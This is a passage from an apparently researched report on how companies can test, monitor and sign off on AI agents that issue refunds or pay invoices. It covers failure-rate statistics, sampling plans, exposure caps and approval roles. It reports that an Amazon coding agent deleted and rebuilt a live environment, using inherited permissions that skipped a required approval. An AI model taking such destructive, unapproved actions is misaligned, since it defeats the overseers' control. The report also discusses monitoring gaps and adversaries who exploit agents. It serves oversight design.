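In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) use a similar bet to estimate how likely the next case is to reveal a new kind of failure. They tried it on records of real coding agents, with the failures sorted into 538 kinds. They needed 3,045 labelled sessions on average to show that this probability was below 10 percent. Only 29 cases without a failure would be enough to show that an agent's failure rate is below 10 percent. The difference is so large because coding agents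 fail in many different ways, most of them rare.

Li and colleagues reduced the labelling by having a cheap AI labeller judge every session and checking only some of its answers. This version needed 896 reliable labels on average, but 8,943 sessions. The "reliable" labels also came from an AI model, so the experiment is a better test of the statistics than of the ability to recognise a failure.

Clerks miss failures too. *Scan the Skill* warns that a clean record under review may be evidence about the reviewer instead of the agent. The retailer can avoid most of this problem by counting every rejection as a failure and not starting again after each one. Clerks may still approve bad refunds without reading them, which the retailer can measure by slipping in some refunds it knows to be wrong. If clerks catch only 80 percent of those, a measured bound of 1 percent should be corrected to 1.25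 percent.

### How much of the agent's work to check

After an agent stops needing approval, the retailer still has to decide how many of the agent's refunds to check. Factories have the same problem with deliveries of parts. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a random sample from each batch and uses the result to accept or reject the whole batch. The 1999 edition of the international standard ISO 2859-1 has tables showing how many parts to inspect and how many defective ones to allow. For a batch of 2,000 parts and a quality limit of 1 percent, the buyer normally inspects 125 parts and accepts the batch if no more than 3 are defective.

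This is lenient. A batch with 5 percent defects still gets through about 12 percent of the time. The plan mainly protects good suppliers, whose batches pass 96 percent of the time if 1 percent of the parts are defective. The zero-failure test, by contrast, would almost always reject an agent that failed 1 percent of the time. ISO protects the buyer largely by changing the inspection as the supplier's record changes. For this batch size, the rules are:

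- If two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail, the buyer moves to tightened inspection and allows only 2 defects.
- If five batches in a row then pass, inspection returns to normal.
- If five batches in total fail under tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting deliveries until the supplier has improved.
- If ten batches in a row have no more than 2 defects under normal inspection, the buyer may move to reduced inspection and check only 50 parts. Production must also be steady, and the authority responsible for the inspection must agree.
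- If one batch fails under reduced inspection, or production becomes irregular, inspection returns to normal.

The table shows a proposed version for an agent that issues 2,000 small refunds a week. A newly promoted agent would start at the tightened level, although ISO usually starts suppliers at the normal level.

| Level | What clerks check | When they check more | When they check less |
|---|---|---|---|
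| Full approval | Every refund | Already the maximum | The agent passes a gate |
| Tightened | 125 a week, up to 2 errors allowed | Five weeks in total fail | Five weeks in a row pass |
| Normal | 125 a week, up to 3 errors allowed | Two weeks out of five fail | Ten weeks in a row with no more than 2 errors, no change to the agent, and the manager agrees |
| Reduced | 50 a week, up to 1 error allowed | One week fails, or the model, tools or customers change | Already the minimum |

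Unlike a buyer who can return a bad batch, the retailer can't easily recover refunds it has paid. If it holds refunds for 24 hours, clerks should check their daily share before the money is sent. They will then stop the errors they find, and after a bad day the retailer can also hold the remaining refunds.

The sample of work that people check has to be random. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's own reports that people review at most 0.0001 percent of its agents' activity. AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those. Reading flagged transcripts is a sensible way to find problems, but it doesn't show how many the monitors miss. If people read 50 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and found no problems, they could be 95 percent confident that less than about 5.8 percent of unflagged transcripts contained any.

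A small random sample is likely to find only common problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work would fail. If only 1 percent would fail, the chance drops to 16 percent.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, a clerk would have to check almost 3 million refunds, which is about 25 years of work. Aviation has a stricter target, less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot show that complex software meets a target like this.

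Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long the tests would take. If the software is allowed to fail on only one in a billion 10-hour missions, its average time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. Testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to expect one failure.

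Fixing faults during testing does not shorten the required testing time enough. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, used data from a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 percent per input to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures are found early, so the ones left at the end rarely cause failures.

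Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs in service but can process test inputs quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take 1.3 years. An office agent is closer to this than a flight computer, since a supplier can run many copies of it on simulated refunds overnight. But somebody still has to check whether each answer was right, and the simulated customers have to behave like real ones.

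In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider an observer who knows only that a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. They put the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one tenth. For even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer would need to have already seen a billion.

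Better odds than these require some reason to trust the program before the test. Littlewood and Strigini found that the usual reasons, such as a good development process, success with similar products and mathematical proofs, each left too much doubt. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) showed how much a little doubt matters. Suppose the probability of an accident is one in 10 million if a safety argument is right, but there is a 10 percent chance that the argument is wrong and the probability is one in 100. The overall probability is then about one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

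Littlewood and Strigini discuss designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable, though they warn that it is hard to work out how a computer's failures would affect everything around it. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let a plant assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needed other safety mechanisms as well.

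### Building confidence from past operation

Many years later, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) offered a partial answer to this pessimism. A company deciding whether to start the next stage needs to know how likely it is to get through that stage, not the failure rate over the system's whole life, and by the end of the stage it will have more evidence. The paper works out the mathematics for self-driving cars. With road tests alone, it would take 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that such cars match the average American driver.

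Their method starts with the probability, judged before operation begins, that the system has no dangerous fault. If it has none, it will never cause an accident. If it has one, the method uses the failure rate that gives the worst prediction. That rate is moderate, because a frequent fault would have shown up already and a very rare one would probably cause no failure in the next stage either. The result is a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation for which the company can be, say, 95 percent confident of having no accident.

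| Confidence beforehand that there is no dangerous fault | Horizon at 95 percent confidence, after 10,000 clean actions |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2,000 more actions |
| 72 percent | 5,000 |
| 82 percent | 10,000 |
| 92 percent | 50,000 |

A company that was 82 percent sure at the start can therefore double its total experience, then double it again if nothing goes wrong. The horizon is an amount of work, so a system that does more each day uses it up sooner. An agent that goes from 1,000 actions a day to 5,000 uses up a horizon of 10,000 actions in two days instead of ten.

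This is a sound argument for widening authority in steps, but it rests on strong assumptions. The system mustn't change, future cases must be like past ones, and accidents on different cases must be independent. There must also have been no accidents, because even one would undermine all the confidence the method had built up. Somebody also has to justify the starting probability, because if the company picks 92 percent just to expand quickly, the calculation will support expansion.

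Bishop and colleagues think a high starting probability could be reasonable for a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes for a fixed obstacle, but generally not for complex control systems that rely on machine learning. The method therefore suits the software that enforces the retailer's refund cap better than the agent, because the software may well be free of faults, while everyone expects the agent to get some refunds wrong. For complex systems, Bishop and colleagues suggest that a company could instead start from its confidence that the failure rate is too low to matter during the next stage. The retailer could try this for severe events, such as a leak of customer files, but would need good evidence for that confidence.

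Replacing the model also breaks the assumption that the system stays the same. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that carry over evidence from an old version by assuming the new one is an improvement. That assumption is hard to justify for an agent, since a new model can be better on average and still get something wrong that the old one always got right.

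### Where agents break the assumptions

A thousand test runs may provide much less evidence than a thousand separate refunds. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) observes that five attempts at the same booking task succeed or fail together, because most of the difficulty lies in the task. Suppose the retailer runs its agent five times on each of 200 old refunds, and the five results always agree. Counting these as 1,000 clean cases gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the failure rate, but the test covers only 200 separate refunds, which support a bound of 1.5 percent. Live refunds can be related too, for instance when one faulty product causes hundreds of similar claims.

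The assumption that tests are independent also matters more as the evidence grows. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that the assumption makes little difference at first but can eventually lead to the most optimistic confidence that the assessor's prior beliefs allow. An assessor who suspects that the tests are related may even lose confidence as failure-free results accumulate, because the results start to look like one test repeated many times. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), this doesn't happen if the system could be entirely free of faults, which is more plausible for a simple reactor shutdown system than for an AI agent.

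Using a second agent to check the first can add little protection when both are copies of the same model. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When the two agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90 percent of the missions where at least one did. Suppose each copy fails 5 percent of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on 0.25 percent of missions. With 90 percent overlap, both would fail together on about 4.7 percent, and the second copy would catch only about one in twenty of the first copy's failures.

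Replacing the second agent with a different model reduced the overlap significantly, but using a model from a different company did not reduce it further. The 90 percent figure comes from one small model in one arrangement, so it may not apply elsewhere. Before the retailer counts a second agent as a safeguard, it should measure the overlap for its own pair by giving both agents the same refund cases with known answers.

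Fraudsters choose which cases they send. If the agent mishandles one unusual kind of receipt that appears in 1 of 10,000 ordinary refunds, it fails on 0.01 percent of them but on 100 percent of the requests from a gang that has found the receipt. More testing before approval doesn't solve this, because an attacker can wait until the agent is approved. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite test can rule out such an attacker, though continued monitoring with the power to revoke approval can limit the harm.

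The formula also counts every failure equally, whatever it costs. An agent could handle 2,995 refunds of $20 correctly and then lose more on one $5,000 refund than it would have lost on 200 of the small ones. The retailer needs a separate record for each size of refund, but it will have the least evidence about large refunds because they are rare.

### Capping the exposure

A retailer that can't show that its agent almost never fails can still limit what the failures would cost. It multiplies three numbers:

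exposure = bound on the failure rate × number of actions before the next review × largest loss per action

Suppose the retailer is willing to risk $3,000 between reviews. The table shows some ways to stay within that amount.

| Clean refunds so far | Bound on the failure rate | Largest refund | Refunds before the next review | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5 percent | $20 | 3,000 | $3,000 |
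| 299 | 1 percent | $50 | 6,000 | $3,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1 percent | $50 | 60,000 | $3,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1 percent | $500 | 6,000 | $3,000 |

With 2,995 clean refunds instead of 299, the retailer can wait ten times as long before the next review or allow refunds ten times as large, but not both. If it chooses larger refunds, enough of the 2,995 must be large to support the bound for large refunds. The retailer could collect that evidence by letting the agent decide large refunds while clerks still approve them.

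The exposure is an average, so the retailer could lose more. With a failure rate of 1 percent and 6,000 refunds of $50, it should expect 60 bad refunds, which would cost $3,000. About 19 times out of 20 it will have no more than 73, which would cost $3,650. With a rate of 0.1 percent and 6,000 refunds of $500, it should expect 6 bad refunds, which would also cost $3,000, but the 19-in-20 limit is 10, or $5,000. The retailer therefore needs a larger margin above the average when the losses are few and large.

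*Scan the Skill* gives another reason to calculate the total. Even a 0.5 percent failure rate means five expected failures over 1,000 unattended actions, and a 99.3 percent chance of at least one. If the retailer could not tolerate a single failure, it should start from the number of actions it plans to allow and work back to the failure rate it needs.

The calculation doesn't cover an attacker who has found a trick that always works. For that case the retailer should leave out the failure rate and multiply the number of refunds by the amount of each. Six thousand refunds of $50 come to $300,000, a hundred times the planned exposure. A daily cap on the account limits this loss whatever the agent's record, so the retailer needs the cap as well as the run of failure-free refunds.

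The same arithmetic supports denying an agent permission for some actions altogether. Suppose an agent has permission to publish the customer database, and doing so would cost the retailer $50 million. Even after 29,956 actions without a failure, the 0.01 percent bound on the failure rate allows an expected loss of $5,000 for each further action, or $5 million for a thousand.

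## Who signs off, and does a signature make the decision safer?

A retailer can calculate how much its refund agent might lose between reviews, but someone still has to decide whether to accept that loss. A sign-off records that person's approval and makes them answerable for the decision. It can make the decision safer if the signer has good evidence, time to read it, and the freedom to refuse without being punished, but otherwise it mainly identifies whom to blame afterwards.

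### What each party signs for

The people who sign at an industrial acceptance vouch for different things. The supplier vouches that the equipment meets the specification. If it doesn't, the supplier may have to pay for repairs and wait longer for its money. The owner takes on most of the risk of later loss by accepting the equipment, but loses income for every week the plant stands idle.

NRC's *AP1000 Startup Test Inspections* (2019), a procedure for inspectors at one type of Westinghouse reactor, requires the owner's operations managers to review every test procedure, whoever wrote it. Their staff have to run the plant, so they might notice, for example, that a procedure needs one operator at two panels at once. If the managers approve a plant that their staff can't control, the staff may get hurt, and reactor operators may lose the personal licences they need for the job.

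Many contracts also name an engineer who decides whether the plant has passed. Under FIDIC's standard contracts, this engineer issues the Taking-Over Certificate, although the owner appoints and pays the engineer. An engineer who certifies a faulty plant risks a damaged reputation and perhaps a lawsuit.

A regulator checks on the public's behalf that the owner has followed the rules. NRC inspectors review at least four start-up tests at each new unit, and the agency allows about 80 hours for each. They do their own technical analysis of the results instead of just looking for signatures. But the owner doesn't have to delay a test if the inspector is late. The regulator earns nothing when a plant opens on time, so it can refuse approval more easily than anyone else involved, and may do so too often.

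The test results normally go to a committee of the plant superintendent and the site managers of the reactor supplier and the engineering firm. A quality assurance group or another independent body often reviews them too. Testers may mark individual steps with initials or a stamp, but each mark must be traceable to a particular person, so that investigators know whom to ask if, for example, a valve was in the wrong position.

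### Who could sign for an agent

The table proposes counterparts for an AI agent. Each person signs only for what they are in a position to know.

| Role | What the signature covers | May propose more authority | May approve it | May veto it | May withdraw authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Test results and known faults of a named version | Yes | No | No | Only by withdrawing the model |
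| Deployment owner | The business accepts the remaining losses | Yes | Yes, jointly with risk staff | Yes | Yes |
| System and data owners | The agent may use their system or records | No | For their own system | For their own system | For their own system |
| Security and risk staff | The limits work and the results meet the pass marks | No | Yes, jointly with the deployment owner | Yes | Yes |
| Daily supervisor | Staff can follow the agent's work and stop it | Yes | No | Until staff are ready | Yes, immediately |
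| Independent assessor | The evidence supports the supplier's and owner's claims | No | No | At high-stakes gates, if the company agrees beforehand | May only recommend it |

Expanding the agent's authority takes more than one person, but any of the company's own people in the table can reduce it alone, at least for their own system. A supervisor who sees the agent repeatedly paying the same customer at 2 a.m. shouldn't need anyone's signature to stop it. Restoring the authority would take a new approval.

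The deployment owner's department gets the savings from the agent, so it should also bear the losses. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, takes a similar view in an interview for *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026). He says the business leader who approved the agent's use should own the outcome, and the head of security should own the limits on the agent. Otherwise, he adds, security ends up owning business decisions because nobody else has been named.

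Risk staff have the opposite incentive. They get blamed for incidents and rarely get credit for savings, so they may refuse too often. This conflict is useful because it partly replaces the one between buyer and supplier, which is missing when a company accepts its own agent. To prevent indefinite delay, the retailer could require a written reason for any veto within ten working days and let a senior executive overrule the veto in their own name.

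The World Economic Forum playbook tells companies to decide in advance what happens if the risk owner and the person running the agent disagree. A sensible default is to leave the agent's authority unchanged until they agree, unless one of them wants to reduce it.

### What companies do now

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveys its readers and panel members about how they use agents. Plumb (2026) reports its July and August results in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. In July, 75 percent of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents said they allowed some changes to live systems on automated test results alone, or were building towards this within a year. In August the figure fell to 56 percent, made up of 32 percent who already allowed it and 24 percent who were working on it. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from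 20 to 42 percent.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organizations with autonomous agents. VentureBeat surveyed a different, self-selected group each month. The August group included more people who made the final decision on buying AI, but the figure fell among these decision-makers too, from 88 to 61 percent. Machine Learning Times described another wave of the research, in which two-thirds allowed or planned such changes. The surveys show that many of these companies have doubts about automated approval, but are weak evidence that a fifth of companies changed their minds in a month.

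The respondents had good reason for doubt, since 61 percent of those whose organizations tested AI before release had seen at least one agent or feature pass its tests and then fail with customers in the previous year.

The survey Zorz describes is larger, with 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said they now let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year ago, but only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. If everyone answered both questions, at least 21 percent had stopped approving some actions beforehand and couldn't audit every action afterwards. Zorz relies on Nandakumara to interpret the results. Nandakumara's company, Illumio, sells software that restricts what systems can reach, so it benefits commercially if readers worry about this gap.

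Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that people verify 69 percent of agents' decisions. This is consistent with the 70 percent figure, because a company can approve most of its agents' decisions and still have dropped approval for some. "Verify" may also include checks made after the agent has acted.

### Did Amazon require senior approval?

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon planned to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, after several outages of its shopping site. The newspaper cited an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

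Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It also said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but the reference was deleted before the meeting.

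NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a broader 90-day rule that required engineers to get two reviews for each change to about 335 critical systems, apparently whether or not they had used AI. Amazon therefore seems to have tightened its reviews, but the senior sign-off requirement for AI-assisted changes comes from a disputed press report and shouldn't be cited as company policy.

In an earlier incident, in December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division, Kiro, reportedly deleted and rebuilt a live environment to fix a problem. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, which summarizes another Financial Times story, says such changes normally needed approval from several people. But Kiro had inherited the permissions of an engineer whose access was too broad, so it never triggered the approval requirement.

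Amazon blamed the engineer's permissions, not the AI. The Stack reports that Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. If the newspaper's report is right, Amazon already had a sign-off rule, but its software did not enforce it for this engineer's account. The retailer should test whether its agent can act without the required approval, just as it tests the daily cap.

### Approving a stage and approving an action

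A manager who approves a stage makes one decision, perhaps after a week with the test results, to let the agent issue refunds of up to $50. A clerk who approves individual actions may make 200 decisions a day, such as whether a particular $43 refund should go out. The manager is more likely to make a mistake because of pressure or missing information, and the clerk because of boredom or too much trust in the agent.

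In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the warnings. Many of these overrides were justified because the warnings didn't apply to the patient. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed 30 warnings is likely to read the next one less carefully, and so is a clerk who has correctly approved 30 refunds.

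People also rely too much on automated advice, a tendency called automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that usually told them when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, while students without an aid responded 97 percent. For the same reason, a clerk who sees the agent's recommended refund may miss an error they would have noticed working alone.

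The main argument for a signature is that making people answerable helps prevent errors. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by the same researchers, tested this with students, who made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. A clerk whose manager counts refunds cleared per hour is answerable for speed, which is the wrong target for preventing these errors.

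The result was less encouraging with professional pilots. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found that telling pilots they would be held accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots tend to feel more responsible. In a further study, pairs of students missed as many problems as students working alone. A second signer looking at the same screen may therefore add little, especially if each signer assumes the other has checked.

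These experiments are more than 20 years old and used simulated flights and simple aids. An agent that gives a fluent reason for each refund could reduce the bias or make it worse.

The World Economic Forum playbook acknowledges both problems. It recommends rotating the people who approve, managing their attention, setting escalation time limits that match the agent's speed, and regularly testing them on cases with known answers. It also advises companies to reserve human review for consequential actions and to show reviewers where the agent is uncertain. The playbook gives no measurements of how well these remedies work.

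The cases with known answers are the most useful of these remedies because they show whether the others are working. If clerks review 200 refunds a day and the retailer plants four bad ones among them, it will have 80 results after 20 working days. It can then see whether clerks catch fewer bad refunds late in their shifts, and shorten the shifts if they do. For the time limits, the software must treat a missed deadline as a refusal, or the agent's refunds will go through without approval whenever the clerks are too busy to review them.

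Markus Nispel of the networking company Extreme Networks would go further. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, he argues that people should evaluate outcomes instead of reviewing each action. This is reasonable for small refunds if clerks check a random sample, but it is a poor rule for a $5,000 payment, which the retailer may not get back once it discovers the mistake.

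### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A company's own staff usually know its agent best, so they are the natural choice to assess it. For similar reasons, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets selected employees of manufacturers such as Boeing do much of the certification work on its behalf. These employees have the expertise, but the company seeking approval also pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

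The 737 MAX included new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving its horizontal tail. Boeing originally limited each movement to 0.6 degrees, but during development it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds too. Some of the FAA officials who needed to know about the change did not know about it. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and false readings from that sensor contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

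*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by an international panel of aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved in certifying it to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

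The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, so the crashes don't prove that delegation is always a mistake. A government engineer who hadn't heard about the change to 2.5 degrees could not have assessed it either. But the signers were under pressure, and important information did not reach everyone who needed it. The change also gave MCAS more authority after the original safety assessment. A similar increase in an agent's authority should trigger re-acceptance, and the engineers should give the list of changes directly to the people who sign.

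Personal liability was also limited. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. A company shouldn't assume that fear of prosecution will make its signers careful.

Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and by restricting what it may delegate. The FAA had already taken back the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it returned part of that job to Boeing, and the two began issuing certificates in alternating weeks. A company deploying agents could similarly let the project team decide some low-risk gates and outsiders decide others, then compare the results.

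### Outside assessors at AI companies

The retailer's staff can test how an agent handles refunds, but they can't see how the supplier trained and monitored the underlying model. In late 2026 two large suppliers began letting outside assessors into their offices to examine this.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed its risk report. The team has six people, and Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. This is an improvement on the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which Anthropic had the right to block or redact in any part, although it made no redactions. The company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic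 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A METR report published in November shows how much redactions can matter. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how quickly its models were improving. They took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore had to take much of the support for METR's conclusion on trust.

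OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its own terms in detail:

- Its staff get six weeks at OpenAI, with access to a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access.
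- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.
- OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete, unredacted findings.
- Transluce will report publicly what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

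The last term is especially valuable because it lets readers distinguish an assessor who looked and found nothing from one who wasn't allowed to look. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people spent four months at OpenAI, with a similar right to explain the limits of the work publicly.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the assessors credible and the work valuable but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

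A more basic objection also applies to Anthropic's arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would fail the independence rules for financial auditors because its staff have social ties to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR had itself disclosed such ties, and also that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, which address part of the objection by giving METR the right to publish without a veto. But METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners.

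Publishing a critical report can embarrass a supplier, but a power to stop a release would be stronger, and Transluce's published terms don't include one. The retailer should treat such reports as evidence about the model and still make its own decision about refunds. When it hires an assessor, it can also copy the better terms by sending the full report to its board and publishing a list of any access it refused.

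### What would show that sign-offs reduce harm?

Surgeons have tested something close to a required sign-off. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues studied a checklist that makes the surgical team pause at three points and confirm important details aloud before continuing. At eight hospitals around the world, the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent after the checklist was introduced. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues compared results at 101 hospitals before and after Ontario made checklists compulsory. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, although hospitals reported using the checklist almost every time.

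Neither study randomly assigned hospitals, and Ontario had less room for improvement. The contrast is still a good reason not to count completed forms as evidence of safety.

To test approvals of individual actions, the retailer could randomly send half of the small refunds to clerks for approval and let the agent issue the rest. Accountants would then check both groups without knowing which group each refund came from. If approval cut wrong payments from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, about 4,700 refunds in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The retailer should also count the good refunds that clerks refused and the extra days customers waited.

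Approvals of whole stages are harder to study because a company makes few of them. Amazon could get some evidence of whether its reported 90-day rule worked by comparing outages on the 335 systems with outages on its other systems, before and during the rule. A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the rule's effect, because Amazon introduced it after an unusually bad period and outages would probably have fallen anyway.

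A cheaper test would be to give the approvers a file they ought to reject. The retailer could prepare a request for a higher refund limit in which the test results come from an older version of the model, or one critical case is missing. Someone outside the approval process would know about the defect and stop the request from taking effect. If most of the approvers signed, the retailer would know they were not reading the evidence.

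## A worked gate plan for an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a European hotel group wants an AI agent to pay its small invoices for things like laundry, flowers and plumbing. The group receives 10,000 of these invoices a year, or about 40 each working day, and they average €200. The group is fictional, and no company has tested its plan. Figures with a named source are real, and the rest are assumptions that another company would need to replace with its own numbers.

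At present a clerk compares each invoice with the purchase order, which records what a hotel agreed to buy, and the goods receipt, which records what arrived. If all three match, the clerk pays the invoice.

### How often people and software get it wrong

The hotel group needs to know how well people do this job before it can set a standard for an agent. APQC's benchmark of 1,686 organizations, *Percentage of total annual number of disbursements processed which are duplicate*, gives a median of 1.5 percent for duplicate or erroneous payments. *Paying vendors twice is a problem* (Washington State Auditor's Office, 2022) cites industry experts who put duplicates alone at 0.8 to 2 percent. At the median rate, the group would make 150 wrong payments a year, worth €30,000 at the average payment size. Honest suppliers often return overpayments, so not all of that money would be lost.

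Fraud is rarer but costs far more each time. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, counts 1,217 cases in 2025 in which a criminal diverted a payment that a business meant for a real supplier. The businesses lost £28.0 million, or about £23,000 a case, and got back 38 percent of it. The Association for Financial Professionals' *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026) reports that 76 percent of US organizations experienced attempted or actual payments fraud that year, so the group should expect an attempt.

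Published results for software vary widely. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes a system that reads real companies' invoices. On a sample of 100 documents, it got every required field right 92.5 percent of the time by itself and 98.5 percent of the time with human corrections. At 92.5 percent, it would have about a 4 percent chance of reading one day's 40 invoices without a mistake. Some of those mistakes would not affect a payment, but the hotel group can't assume that an agent will be accurate enough.

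Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, tested 12 models on 80 purchasing tasks, using small real payments to simulated sellers. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. This is encouraging, but 80 tasks without such an error only support an upper bound of 3.7 percent on the error rate. Even with no errors, the 1,980 synthetic cases in *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026), an older test of invoice reconciliation, would only support a bound of about 0.15 percent. To show that an agent is wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time, the group has to collect most of the evidence itself.

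### The six stages

In this plan, a wrong decision is one that would pay the wrong account, pay the wrong amount or pay an invoice twice. A doubtful invoice that the agent passes to a clerk counts neither as a wrong decision nor towards the total. A known supplier is one the group has paid at least three times, at a bank account that hasn't changed for 90 days.

| Stage | Permission | Entry evidence | Pass criterion |
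|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supplier's test | None; the supplier uses copies of old invoices | A named version and its known faults | No wrong decision on 600 ordinary invoices; among 100 faulty ones, every duplicate and changed bank account stopped |
| 2. Shadow running | Read invoices, orders, receipts and past payments | Stage 1 passed by the same version | At most 5 wrong decisions in 1,000, and no more than the clerks make |
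| 3. Drafts | Prepare payments, each of which a clerk releases | Stage 2 results, with the cause of each error | 3,000 drafts, none of them wrong |
| 4. Small payments | Pay known suppliers up to €500 each and €4,000 a day, after a one-day hold | Stage 3 results; clerks caught 90 percent of planted errors | Six months with no payment to a wrong account and at most one error in the sampled checks |
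| 5. Larger payments | Pay known suppliers up to €2,000 each and €6,000 a day, with sampled checks | Stage 4 results; 300 larger drafts, none of them wrong | The same standard as stage 4, at each yearly renewal |
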